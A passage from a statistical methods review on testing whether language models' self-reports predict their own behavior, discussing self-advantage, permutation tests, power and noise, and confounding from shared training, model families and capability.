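The self-advantage is the mean of the diagonal, where reports meet their authors, minus the mean of the other cells:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a M_{a,a} \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} M_{a,b}$$

The diagonal entries average .889 and the off-diagonal entries average .944, so the self-advantage is −.056. On average, the reports fit other models better than they fit the models that wrote them.

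A small self-advantage may only mean that the models are alike. If all three models had described themselves perfectly, the diagonal would be 1 and the other cells would average .889, for a self-advantage of just .11. A study should therefore state the largest self-advantage possible for its set of models. Blandfort and Pawar found an advantage of .02, which is small even relative to that maximum. A much larger one was possible in their data because a model's behavior correlated at only .53 on average with the mean of the other models.

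Another test compares a model's own answers with the average of the other models' self-reports. This test is harder to pass than self-advantage because averaging many reports cancels their individual errors. The average can therefore predict a model's behavior better than the model's own report, even when the model does know something about itself. Comparing the model's report with each of the other reports separately is a better way to isolate self-knowledge.

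The cells of the matrix aren't independent, since each report and each behavior profile appears in several of them. A permutation test handles this by reassigning whole reports to models. For an assignment $\pi$, which pairs the report of model $a$ with the behavior of model $\pi(a)$, the test statistic is the average match:

$$T(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a M_{a,\pi(a)}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{number of assignments with } T(\pi)\ge T(\text{actual})}{N!}$$

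If the reports fit the models that wrote them no better than they fit other models, the actual assignment of reports to models should be typical of all possible assignments. Using self-advantage as the statistic gives the same $p$, because reassigning the reports only changes which cells count as the diagonal.

There are six ways to assign the three reports in the example to the three models. With the average profile removed from both tables, the average match is 1 when each report is assigned to the model it describes. It is 0 for three other assignments and −.50 for the remaining two, one of which is the actual assignment. All six match at least as well as the actual one, so $p$ is 1. With three models, $p$ cannot be lower than 1/6 even if the self-reports are perfect; with four, the minimum is 1/24, or .04. A dozen models have 479 million possible assignments, but a random sample of them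 is enough to estimate $p$.

Blandfort and Pawar use a different permutation test to check whether one prediction method works better than another, for example whether asking about "you" predicts better than asking about AI agents in general. The test randomly flips the sign of the difference between the two methods in each combination of model and evaluation.

### How much there is to know

A failure on these tests means little if the models hardly differ. To measure how much of a model's behavior is its own, Blandfort and Pawar compute what they call the knowable self-specific share:

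$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's measured behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the measurement noise. Dividing $r_{\text{pool}}$ by $c$ corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of reliable variation that the model has in common with the pool, with the rest specific to the model. In their evaluations, the common share ranges from about .04 to about .97.

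In the example, A's behavior correlates at .91 with the average of B and C. If the measurements had no noise, the ceiling $c$ would be 1 and A's share would be .17. If $c$ were .95, A's share would be only .08. When models are very similar, a small error in estimating $c$ can therefore double or halve the result.

Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper bound on what self-knowledge could explain. Some of a model's quirks may be stable but impossible for the model to report. For example, it might give in more often on questions with a particular layout, though nothing in its training taught it to notice this. A single average also can't capture patterns that only some models share. If half the pool gives in on law questions and the other half on chemistry questions, the average will show neither pattern, and the formula will count both as specific to individual models.

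The share also depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding an exact copy of A to the example raises A's correlation with the average of the others to .96 and lowers its share from .17 to .07. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the share only to rank evaluations by how much model-specific behavior they offer. A low correlation between self-reports and behavior is evidence against self-knowledge mainly in evaluations where the share is high.

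### Where the tests can mislead

Suppose a fourth model, D, has behavior and a self-report that both match the average profile exactly. Its deviations are all zero, so the correlation of deviations is undefined. The self-report may reflect self-knowledge, or D may give the same report however it behaves. Tissera and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a hypothetical perceiver, Paige, who correctly sees that Tyler resembles the average person. She may have noticed how typical he is, or she may just know what people are usually like. If Paige rates many people, researchers can check whether she gives more typical descriptions to the more typical ones. A model's self-report describes only one subject, so researchers can't run this check on it.

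It would help to ask each model how it differs from a typical one. Blandfort and Pawar wrote a question like this as training material for a fine-tuning experiment. It gives the number of times a typical language model would answer "yes" to a certain kind of question, and asks how many more or fewer times the model itself would do so. D's correct answer is zero for every trait, while A should answer +10 for caveats. If typical models answered near zero and unusual models did not, the answers across the pool would show that models know how typical they are, though D's zeros alone would not show this.

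A positive partial correlation can reflect skill at reading test questions. Suppose a model is shown the chemistry questions from a pushback test and forecasts that it will give in often because the wrong options are unusually tempting. If the average of the other models doesn't capture this pattern, perhaps because the pool is small, the forecast will add information beyond the average. But the model might have made the same forecast about any other model. This is why Blandfort and Pawar call a positive partial correlation necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge.

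Reading the questions can produce a self-advantage too. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact exam questions and asked them to predict the accuracy of other models, identified by name. The forecasts fitted the forecaster's own accuracy (.28) better than the named model's (.21). A model that finds a question hard apparently predicts that any model will. Cronbach analyzed a similar pattern in people as "assumed similarity," the tendency to describe others as like oneself. Such forecasts contain information about the forecaster, but a model can make them without having any description of itself.

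One way to remove this effect is to ask the generic-subject question as well, which is the same question reworded to be about AI assistants in general. Skill at reading the items should help with both versions. Let $S$ be the answer about the model itself and $G$ the generic answer. The test is then whether the difference between them follows the model's departure from the other models:

$$\mathrm{corr}_i\,(S_{m,i}-G_{m,i},\; B_{m,i}-P_{m,i})$$

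Self-knowledge should make this correlation positive, but Blandfort and Pawar found values close to zero. The test can fail, however, because a model asked about itself often states a policy such as "I would not" and answers exactly 0%, while it answers the generic question with an estimated frequency. If a model answers 0% about itself for every item, the difference between its two answers is the generic answer with its sign reversed, so the correlation no longer tests the model's self-reports.

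None of the four tests can distinguish self-knowledge from a model repeating its developer's published description of it. If that description is accurate and specific, the model's self-report will fit it better than it fits other models, and the average profile won't explain the difference. Blandfort and Pawar check for this by asking six models about all six by name. If a model's reputation explains its self-report, other models trained on the same text should describe it about as well as it describes itself. On questions about accuracy by school subject, models predicted their own results about as well as other models predicted them (.16 against .15).

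The check would have been less conclusive if the models had predicted themselves better. The training data of a model trained last year can't describe one released this month, and a developer may train a model on an unpublished description of it. In either case, a model could beat the others at describing itself by repeating what it learned in training.

Contreras suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may shape how models describe themselves without making their behavior match. For example, models might call themselves careful whether or not they act carefully. Subtracting the average report removes a description that every developer trains in, but it leaves the differences between developers' descriptions. Those differences will look like self-knowledge wherever the same training also produced the behavior described. Limiting both tables to behaviors that no developer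 has described or trained for would reduce this problem, but outside researchers usually can't find out which behaviors those are.

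## When a low correlation is informative: number of models, noise and range

A between-model correlation near zero may mean that models lack self-knowledge. It may also mean that the study included too few models, that the measurements were too noisy, or that the models barely differed. Researchers have to rule out these other explanations before counting a low correlation as evidence against self-knowledge.

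### How many models a study needs

A correlation from a small pool depends heavily on which models happen to be in it. To work out how heavily, statisticians convert it to Fisher's z:

$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains that z is roughly normally distributed across repeated samples of $N$ models, with variance $1/(N-3)$. A 95% interval for z therefore extends $1.96/\sqrt{N-3}$ on either side of the observed value, and converting both ends back gives the interval for r.

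A correlation of .09 across 25 models has a Fisher z of .09. The 95% confidence interval extends .42 on either side of that z, which converts back to correlations from −.32 to +.47. The self-reports could therefore be somewhat misleading, useless, or as informative as people's stated intentions, whose benchmark correlation with behavior is also .47.

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant correlation if the true correlation has a given size. At the 5% level, a result is significant if one at least as far from zero would turn up no more than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. According to StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, the number of models needed for 80% power is approximately

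$$N = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z}\right)^2+3$$

where z comes from the true correlation. For a true correlation of .4, StatsDirect gets 47. For .5, *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* gets 29 from a program that does the calculation. The table adds two smaller correlations and the power of two pool sizes, 25 and 12.

| True correlation | Models needed for 80% power | Power with 25 models | Power with 12 models |
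|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 29 | 73% | 38% |
| .4 | 47 | 51% | 25% |
| .3 | 85 | 31% | 15% |
| .2 | 194 | 16% | 9% |

To find out whether language models reach the human benchmark of .20 for broad traits, a researcher would need almost eight times as many models as Contreras had. This is a minimum, because the estimate assumes the models are independent, and pools usually contain related models.

With 25 models, a correlation must be at least about .40 in either direction to be significant, and with 12 the threshold is about .58. If the true correlation is .2, a study of 25 models will usually find no significant correlation, and any significant positive result will be at least about twice the true value. Small studies of the same modest correlation can therefore produce a mix of null results and large correlations.

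### Noise weakens correlations

Measurement noise lowers a correlation even when the pool is large. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not noise. If $\rho_R$ is the reliability of the self-reports and $\rho_B$ that of the measured behavior, the correlation to expect is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_R\,\rho_B}$$

Statisticians call this weakening "attenuation." Suppose the true correlation is .5, the self-reports have a reliability of .9, and the behavior has a reliability of .4. The expected correlation is then .5 × √(.9 × .4) = .30, and the number of models needed for 80% power rises from 29 to 85. Even if the true correlation were 1, the expected correlation would be only .60.

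The reliability of .4 in this example is realistic, since Contreras estimated reliabilities of only .31 to .62 for his human ratings. Questionnaires are easy to repeat, but judging open-ended behavior requires people or carefully checked automatic graders.

Charles Spearman's 1904 correction reverses the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed .30 becomes .30/.6, or .50. The correction estimates the correlation under perfect measurement, but it adds no evidence. With 25 models, the interval around an observed .30 runs from −.11 to .62. Dividing both ends by .6 gives −.18 to 1.04, which is wider, still includes zero, and extends past the highest possible correlation.

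Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the reliabilities as known. Researchers usually estimate them from the same models. They split each model's ratings into two random halves, correlate the halves across models, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to work out the reliability of the full set:

$$\rho = \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

A correlation of .25 between halves gives a reliability of .40. But with 25 models, the interval around that correlation runs from −.16 to .59, so the reliability could be anything from zero to .74. The corrected correlation in the example would be .37 with a reliability of .74, and 1 with a reliability of .10. Averaging over many random splits (Contreras used 1,000) reduces the noise from how the data were split, but not the noise from which models and ratings the study collected. He warns that this remaining noise also affects his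 corrected correlations.

Researchers also have to decide which kinds of variation count as noise. In Contreras's data, trait scores from the first 15 runs of the questionnaire correlated at .965 or more with scores from the last 15. When he asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible responses, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the questionnaire (an average correlation of −.07). The self-reports are almost perfectly reliable if only variation between runs counts as noise, but not if variation between question formats counts too. Correcting for variation between runs doesn't correct for variation between formats.

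### Estimating a noise ceiling

Noise in the behavioral data limits how strongly any predictor can correlate with behavior. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of the behavior's reliability, so a reliability of .4 gives a ceiling of .63. The ceiling leaves out noise in the self-reports because an evaluator who relies on them has to accept that noise.

When the behavior is a rate, such as the share of questions on which a model gives in, the ceiling can come from a simulation. Blandfort and Pawar ran one for each combination of model and evaluation:

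1. Take the measured rate in each situation and the number of attempts behind it.
2. Simulate all the attempts again, like flips of a coin that lands heads at the measured rate. Do this twice.
3. Correlate the two sets of simulated rates across situations.
4. Repeat with 300 pairs, average the correlations to get the reliability, and take the square root.

The same procedure works for a between-model correlation, with models in place of situations.

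If a model gives in on about 30% of questions and is tested on 20 questions per school subject, chance alone will move a subject's measured rate by about 10 percentage points, since the standard deviation is √(.3 × .7/20) = .10. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across subjects, the reliability is about .68, and a forecaster who knew every true rate exactly would get a correlation of .83, which is the ceiling. If their standard deviation is only 5 points, the reliability is about .19 and the ceiling is .44.

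The simulation can set the ceiling too high. Measured rates vary more than true rates because they already include noise, and the simulation treats all the measured variation as real. In the example with 5 points of true variation, it would put the reliability at about .57 instead of .19. Even if the true rate were identical in every subject, it would give about .51.

Blandfort and Pawar keep a combination of model and evaluation if its reliability is at least .5, and they describe no correction for this bias. Some of the behavior they kept may therefore be noisier than its ceiling suggests. An inflated ceiling also inflates their estimate of how much behavior is specific to one model, because noise doesn't correlate with other models' behavior and so is counted as model-specific. The problem should be worst where there are few attempts per situation, as in the evaluation where a model acts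 as an airline's service agent, which has only eight attempts per task.

A simple remedy is to subtract the expected noise from the measured variance. For measured rates $\hat p_i$ with $n$ attempts each, the reliability is approximately

$$\rho_B = 1-\frac{\text{mean of }\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(n-1)}{\text{variance of }\hat p_i}$$

which gives the correct .19 in the example. Measuring the behavior twice and correlating the two results also works.

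Researchers discard behavior measured so unreliably that even perfect self-knowledge would produce a low correlation. Blandfort and Pawar dropped six combinations for low reliability and another nine because the model never did the harmful thing. Their reliability rule uses only the measured behavior, so it can't favor one way of asking over another. An earlier version required the lower end of the interval around the reliability estimate to pass the cutoff. They abandoned it because covering few situations makes the interval wide, so the rule excluded some well-measured behavior.

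However, a model that never misbehaves should usually stay in a between-model comparison. Its correlation across situations is undefined, but its overall rate of 0% is a valid data point. If it also reports 0% while worse-behaved models report higher rates, that is the pattern we would expect from self-knowledge. Dropping such models would leave out the safest ones and shrink the differences between models that the study needs.

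A measured rate of zero still has some uncertainty. A model that never gives in during 20 attempts could have a true rate of giving in as high as 14%, because at that rate it would still not give in on any of the 20 about 5% of the time.

### When models barely differ

A correlation also shrinks when the pool covers only a narrow range of models, even if the link between self-reports and behavior stays the same. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the self-reports in the narrow pool divided by that in a broader one. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it, selecting models with similar self-reports changes the correlation to

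$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of .5 to .28 and raises the number of models needed for 80% power from 29 to about 100. The same formula applies if the researcher selects models that behave similarly. A pool of the newest assistants from large companies may therefore give a lower correlation than one that also includes older and smaller models, though neither result is wrong.

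Narrow ranges also lower reliability, because the noise doesn't shrink along with the real differences between models. Halving the standard deviation of the true scores lowers a reliability of .9 to .69, and one of .4 to .14.

Models can give similar self-reports even when the pool is varied. In Contreras's study, every model rejected a deferential description of itself, and the scores ran only from 1.01 to 1.98 on a five-point scale. With so little variation, one model can determine the correlation. For example, if 24 models report never giving in and one reports giving in 5% of the time, the correlation depends entirely on how far that model's measured rate is from the average. If it is two standard deviations above, the correlation will be .41, just enough for significance with 25 models.

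A low correlation is uninformative if the models all behave alike. But if they behave differently and all describe themselves in the same way, the uniformity of the self-reports is itself a finding. Correcting for restricted range would then be a mistake, because it would estimate how well self-reports would predict behavior if the models gave more varied answers.

The question format could still be causing the low correlations, for example if models round small rates down to zero. Blandfort and Pawar tried discouraging answers of zero and quoting typical rates to the models. This produced more nonzero answers, but the correlations with behavior fell. Where the forecasts varied, they were consistent, with split-half reliabilities of .8 to .95, so random variation in the answers can't explain why they predicted behavior so poorly.

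### What more data per model can buy

More questions, runs and ratings make each model's score more precise. If the additional measurements are of the same quality, multiplying their number by $k$ changes a reliability of $\rho$ to

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, with a true correlation of .5, a self-report reliability of .9 and a behavior reliability of .4.

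| Behavioral data per model | Behavior reliability | Expected correlation | Models for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | .40 | .30 | 85 |
| 2 times as much | .57 | .36 | 59 |
| 4 times as much | .73 | .40 | 46 |
| 10 times as much | .87 | .44 | 38 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .47 | 33 |

The first additional ratings help most. If a researcher can find only 25 models, collecting four times as many ratings raises statistical power from 31% to about 52%. Even perfect measurement of both self-reports and behavior would raise it only to 73%, because the correlation would still depend on which models happened to be in the sample.

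The additional data also have to vary whatever the researcher wants to average out. Running the same 20 prompts a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how a model behaves on those prompts, but the models might rank differently on another 20. Reducing this uncertainty requires new prompts.

Testing more traits also helps because chance errors in the between-model correlations for each trait partly cancel out when averaged. Contreras's average correlation of .09 across five traits has an interval from −.07 to .18, much narrower than the interval for one trait. This is good evidence against a moderate average correlation, but models could still report one trait well even if the average is near zero.

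A correlation across a single model's traits also needs many traits. With five, it has to reach .88 to be significant. In their final test, Blandfort and Pawar use between 7 and 33 situations per combination of model and evaluation. With seven situations, the correlation has to reach .75, so they draw their main conclusions from averages over many combinations.

### Choosing what to resample

Researchers often compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap instead of Fisher's formula. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate the correlation. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval's meaning depends on which units of the data they resample.

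| What the researcher redraws | What the interval is about |
|---|---|
| Models | Other models like these, on the same traits and prompts |
| Prompts | These same models, on other prompts like these |
| Model-by-evaluation cells | Other cells like these, if the cells are independent |
| Models and evaluations, separately | Other models on other evaluations |

A claim that language models in general lack self-knowledge needs a confidence interval based on resampling models. Contreras did this for individual human ratings of behavior by resampling whole models, each with all its ratings, so that the 906 ratings were not treated as independent.

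His results for verbosity show how much the choice matters. He calculated a separate correlation across models for each of his 20 prompts, and the average was clearly above zero (.22, p = .008). When he redrew models, the interval included zero. A simple explanation is that the two analyses answer different questions. These 25 models would probably show the relationship again on new prompts, but that doesn't establish that 25 other models would. Contreras concludes instead that averaging over prompts hides a real relationship, but the correlation is higher after averaging, at .40, so averaging didn't weaken it.

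Blandfort and Pawar compute their intervals by resampling cells, each of which is one model on one evaluation. This treats the 93 usable cells, which come from 12 model entries and nine evaluations, as independent, even though cells from the same model or evaluation have things in common. If results from the same model correlated at .2 with one another, an interval for new models should be about 1.5 times as wide. The cell-based intervals reasonably describe how consistent the results are within this collection, but they are probably too narrow for claims about new models or new kinds of behavior.

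Resampling models and evaluations separately would be more suitable, but a bootstrap can't compensate for a small pool, because resampling twelve models cannot produce a kind of model that isn't among them.

### Reporting a null result

"Not significant" can describe a correlation that is almost certainly tiny or one that the study measured very imprecisely. The confidence interval distinguishes the two, so papers should report it before significance. A correlation of .02 with an interval from −.05 to .09 rules out any useful self-report, but with 25 models the interval would run from −.38 to .41, which is too wide to rule one out.

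To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The effect counts as negligible if its whole confidence interval lies between minus and plus that margin. The usual test uses a 90% interval, but Blandfort and Pawar use the stricter 95%. With a margin of .20 and a 95% interval, a researcher who observed a correlation of zero would still need about 97 models to call the effect negligible.

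Blandfort and Pawar set their margin at .05, a fifth of the correlation their best way of asking models about themselves had reached on development data. They also decided beforehand which wording each possible interval would justify. Asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general changed the correlation by −.03, with an interval from −.10 to +.04. The interval extends below −.05, so the two questions don't count as equivalent, but it stays below +.05, which supports the claim that asking about the model itself has no advantage greater than .05. The interval comes from redrawing cells, and a slightly wider one would not have supported that claim.

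Their comparison of large and small models gave +.02, with an interval from −.12 to +.17. They had expected to rule out an advantage above .05 for large models, but could report only that they hadn't detected one.

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, exclusion rules and margins before seeing the results. Without it, a researcher could claim a null result by choosing a margin just wide enough to contain the interval, or by dropping the evaluations where self-reports did well. Preregistration also protects against false positives. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts had a self-advantage of .21 in one evaluation and .17 in another on their development data. They predicted that this advantage would recur on data they had set aside, but the values there were −.11 and +.03.

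Contreras preregistered his study, but an early version of his analysis didn't reverse the scores of some items, so agreement with opposite statements counted in the same direction. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated at −.42 with the correct ones, and a positive correlation with behavior disappeared after he fixed the error. An error like this can also hide a real correlation, so researchers should check the scoring before they interpret a null result.

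Testing more traits makes it more likely that at least one correlation will be significant by chance. If no trait has a true correlation and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the .05 level is 23% with five tests and 72% with 25. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. With 25 models and five traits, the largest correlation then has to reach about .51 instead of .40. When Contreras correlated his five traits with the Big Five, giving 25 tests, the largest correlation was .53 and none was significant after correction.

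The correction reduces false positives but makes it easier to miss a real correlation. A list of traits whose correlations were not significant after correction is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge, and readers also need the interval for each trait. If the main claim is about self-reports in general, preregistering one average across traits avoids most of this loss of power.

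## Shared training, family resemblance and model size

The power calculations so far treat every model as an independent case, but a pool usually contains several models from the same family, meaning they come from one developer or one base model and share data, training recipe or weights. Ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow. Shared training can also make self-reports match behavior even if no model has self-knowledge. Testing more families makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this misleading match.

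### Effective sample size

Suppose a researcher tests 24 models, three from each of eight families, on a trait where self-reports have no true relationship to behavior. One family happens to describe itself as unusually deferential and also happens to be so. Because its three members resemble one another, this single coincidence enters the correlation three times. With $m$ models per family, the variance of the correlation grows by a factor of about

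$$1+(m-1)\,w_R\,w_B$$

where $w_R$ is the correlation between the self-reports of two models from the same family, and $w_B$ is the same for their behavior. The formula multiplies them because a coincidence repeats only if relatives share both the report and the behavior. If both are .6, the factor is 1 + 2 × .6 × .6 = 1.72. Dividing 24 by 1.72 gives an effective sample size of about 14, which is the number of independent models that would carry as much information.

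If the study finds a correlation of .45, the 95% interval for 24 independent models runs from .06 to .72, so the result is significant. For 14 independent models, the interval runs from −.11 to .79, and the same correlation is not significant. When the true correlation is zero, a researcher who ignores model families will get a significant result about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

The loss in effective sample size depends on how closely models in the same family resemble each other in both behavior and self-reports. If they are similar in behavior but not in self-reports, the factor is 1 and nothing is lost. If they are identical in both, the effective sample size is the number of families. Adding more models from the same eight families helps less and less, and with both correlations at .6, even an unlimited number of them would give an effective sample size of only 22.

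Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. With unequal families, $m-1$ becomes the average number of relatives each model has in the pool. A pool with ten models from one family and 14 unrelated ones has an average of 3.75, which gives a factor of 2.35 and an effective sample size of 10. Contreras's pool is better balanced. If the four developers that supplied several sizes had three models each and the other 13 developers had one each, his 25 models would have an effective sample size of about 19, again assuming correlations of .6. The value of .6 is only an illustration, and a pool with a handful of families can't provide a precise estimate of it.

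### When training sets both the report and the behavior

A developer can train a whole family of models, like the single model in the earlier example, both to hedge and to call themselves careful. Self-described care will then correlate with actual care across families, but within each family, the model that calls itself most careful may be no more careful than the others.

Linguists know this problem well, because languages inherit features from common ancestors. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) gives an example from 1,182 languages, in which those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds (correlation .39, interval .34 to .44). The correlation was .58 between language families but −.07 within them. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas, so he concludes that geography and historical accident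 produced the pattern. The obvious interpretation, that a growing population adds sounds to a language, was wrong even though the large sample made the correlation very precise.

A developer could shape both the self-reports and the behavior of its language models, which would produce a correlation across model families even if the models had no self-knowledge. But models from a cautious developer may also have self-knowledge of their caution, and the correlation can't distinguish the two cases. It is also less useful in practice than it seems, because it ranks developers, and anyone choosing a model already knows who made it.

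The boundaries between model families are also unclear. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, point out that most new models inherit training data or starting weights from existing ones. A developer can also train a model on text written by a competitor's model. The new model may then pick up how the competitor's model describes itself, along with some of its behavior, and a researcher who groups models by company will count the two as unrelated. If the new model picks up only the self-description, its report will describe the competitor's model, which would usually lower the correlation between self-reports and behavior.

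### Size and capability

Even unrelated models can resemble each other because they are equally capable. For instance, larger models may make fewer mistakes and may also have learned to describe themselves more confidently. If capability correlates at .6 with a self-report and at .6 with the matching behavior, and nothing else connects the two, the self-report and the behavior will correlate at .36.

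Differences in capability can also hide self-knowledge. If more capable models give more socially desirable answers while doing more of something undesirable, the correlation between self-reports and behavior across models will be negative. The reports might still predict behavior among equally capable models.

Behavior changes with capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks, and each model had to start the task it picked. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, or creative, like inventing metaphors. Another offered two questions from a set of 200 in ten categories. A third offered two work assignments from different sectors of the economy.

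The researchers compared the choices with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. Scores ranged from 12 to 57. More capable models contradicted themselves less. The chance that three questions would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, correlated with capability at −.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences between questions (.51). They were more averse to tedium, measured by how much more often a model picked the shorter version for tedious chores than for creative ones of similar length. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this aversion correlated with capability at .83. When given free time and a set of tools, more capable models used the tools more (.65).

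Wang and colleagues report that their capability correlations replicated on six other capability indices. This would be expected if a single general factor lay behind most benchmark scores, though it doesn't show how much of the variation such a factor explains. Studies of self-knowledge therefore probably can't determine whether capability is behind a correlation by switching from one index to another.

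### Preferences that most models share

In the same experiments, some behavior varied little between models. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of the ten question categories correlated at about .79. Nearly every model ranked "leisure" questions first, and all 20 avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. Since the models came from ten providers, family membership can't explain most of this agreement. A model could therefore get most of a self-report about these categories right by describing the average model.

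Part of the agreement comes from how the researchers built the leisure category. They had models write freely, then derived questions from the results that would elicit similar text. Models produce similar writing when given no topic (an automatic labeler called 84% of 400 free essays "contemplative"), so their agreement on these questions isn't surprising.

Models differed more on the work assignments, where correlations between pairs were around .5 to .6, with a few near zero or negative. Models tended to resemble others of similar capability. When given tools and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended toward mathematical visualizations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues measured choices but did not collect separate self-reports, so their data cover only the behavioral half of a between-model comparison. A researcher adding self-reports would do better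 to ask about work assignments or free time than about question categories.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. In the pool of 24, this leaves eight models, so a correlation has to reach .71 to be significant. It also discards more data than accurate confidence intervals require, because the 24 models together carried about as much information as 14 independent models. Resampling whole families in the bootstrap keeps every model in the analysis, although eight is a small number of families to resample from.

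Linguists have worked for decades with samples whose members may be related. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes a sample of 50 languages, chosen so that no two came from the same major group, in which three may still be distant relatives. It concludes that a sample large enough for statistics may never be fully independent. Choosing one language model from each developer has a worse problem. A developer can influence both a model's self-reports and its behavior, and that influence shows up in comparisons between developers. The confidence interval can therefore reflect the sampling uncertainty correctly while the correlation itself is biased.

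Leaving out one family at a time shows whether the result depends on a single developer's models. Wang and colleagues did this for capability and tedium aversion. The correlation was weakest without Google's Gemini models, at .49 (p = .05), and the rank correlation without them was .40 (p = .11). Contreras also used this kind of check. It takes almost no extra work, but it would not detect a bias shared by every family. A more demanding version estimates the relationship from all families but one, then predicts the excluded family's behavior from its self-reports. Yax and colleagues tested their predictions of benchmark scores this way.

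Family fixed effects remove everything that the members of a family have in common. The researcher subtracts the family's average report from each report and its average behavior from each behavior, then correlates what is left. This is the same split used earlier to separate within-model from between-model slopes, with families in place of models. It is the strictest of the purely statistical remedies, and it has four costs:

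- Models without relatives drop out. If Contreras's pool has the composition assumed above, 13 of his 25 models would contribute nothing, and the remaining twelve would supply only eight independent deviations.
- Noise takes up a larger share of what remains. If noise accounts for 20% of the variance in behavior and family differences for 60%, subtracting the family averages lowers the reliability from .80 to .50.
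- Real self-knowledge disappears too, if what models know about themselves is mainly what their whole family has in common.
- Siblings often differ mainly in size, so comparisons within families can make size a bigger problem than it was before.

Researchers can control for size with the partial correlation used earlier for the average profile, replacing the profile with capability. Many companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so researchers usually have to use a capability index instead. An imperfect index removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example, where capability alone produced a correlation of .36, an index with a reliability of .8 would leave .10. The control can also remove too much. A small model's report that it makes many mistakes because of its size is correct and useful, but the adjusted correlation doesn't count it.

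Comparing sibling checkpoints avoids some of these problems. For each pair of versions of one model, the researcher subtracts the earlier version's self-report score from the later version's, does the same for behavior, and correlates the changes across many pairs. Whatever the two versions share cancels out. But the changes may be small relative to measurement error. If each measurement has a reliability of .9 and the two versions' scores correlate at .8, the reliability of the change is only .5.

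Few outsiders can get such pairs for the largest commercial models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested unreleased variants of Anthropic's Claude models that shared a base model with the public versions but were trained to avoid refusals. Some older public versions tended to refuse introspective exercises, and their unreleased variants did better. A model may therefore report poorly on itself because of how its developer trained it to talk about itself, even if it has the underlying ability.

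Comparing checkpoints doesn't help if the training between them changed both the behavior and the self-description. Researchers can avoid this problem most reliably by choosing the behavior themselves. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without having seen their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from the developer's habits or from text about AI assistants. However, the experiment only shows what models can report about a habit trained in for the purpose, and this may not carry over to the habits they are released with.

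### Methods from biology and linguistics

Family fixed effects treat all members of a family as equally related. In Jäger's example, Spanish would count as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Biologists had the same problem with species, and in 1985 Joseph Felsenstein found a way to use the whole family tree without discarding data. Two sister species are not independent cases, because they share most of their history. But the difference between them must have arisen after they split, so it is independent of everything that happened elsewhere in the tree.

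Applied to self-reports, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Build a tree of the models, with branch lengths that estimate how far they have diverged.
2. For each pair of closest relatives, subtract one model's report from the other's, and do the same for behavior.
3. Divide each difference by the standard deviation expected for branches of that length. Felsenstein assumed that traits wander at random, so the expected variance grows in proportion to the time since the split.
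4. Replace the pair with an average that stands for their common ancestor, and repeat the process up the tree.
5. Correlate the scaled differences in reports with those in behavior.

A fully branching tree of 24 models gives 23 differences. Macklin-Cordes and Round explain that a later version, phylogenetic regression, puts the same information about relatedness into the error term. It also works with an incomplete tree and with other assumptions about how traits change.

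Jäger shows that using the full language family tree can clarify a correlation that simple family effects leave uncertain. Languages that attach grammatical markers to the front of words also tend to place words like "in" and "under" before the noun. With simple family effects and 422 languages, the correlation within families was .50, with an interval from −.67 to .98. A model that used the full tree estimated the correlation between changes in the two features at .35, with an interval from .07 to .62. For population and number of sounds, the full tree again gave a correlation near zero (−.04), so the method did not produce a relationship in every dataset.

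Trees of language models already exist. Yax and colleagues built theirs from the text that models produce, covering 111 open and 45 closed models. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 lines of mathematics or code, had it continue each one 32 times, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. In their analogy, a model is a population, the beginning of a line is a gene, and a continuation is a variant of that gene. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is

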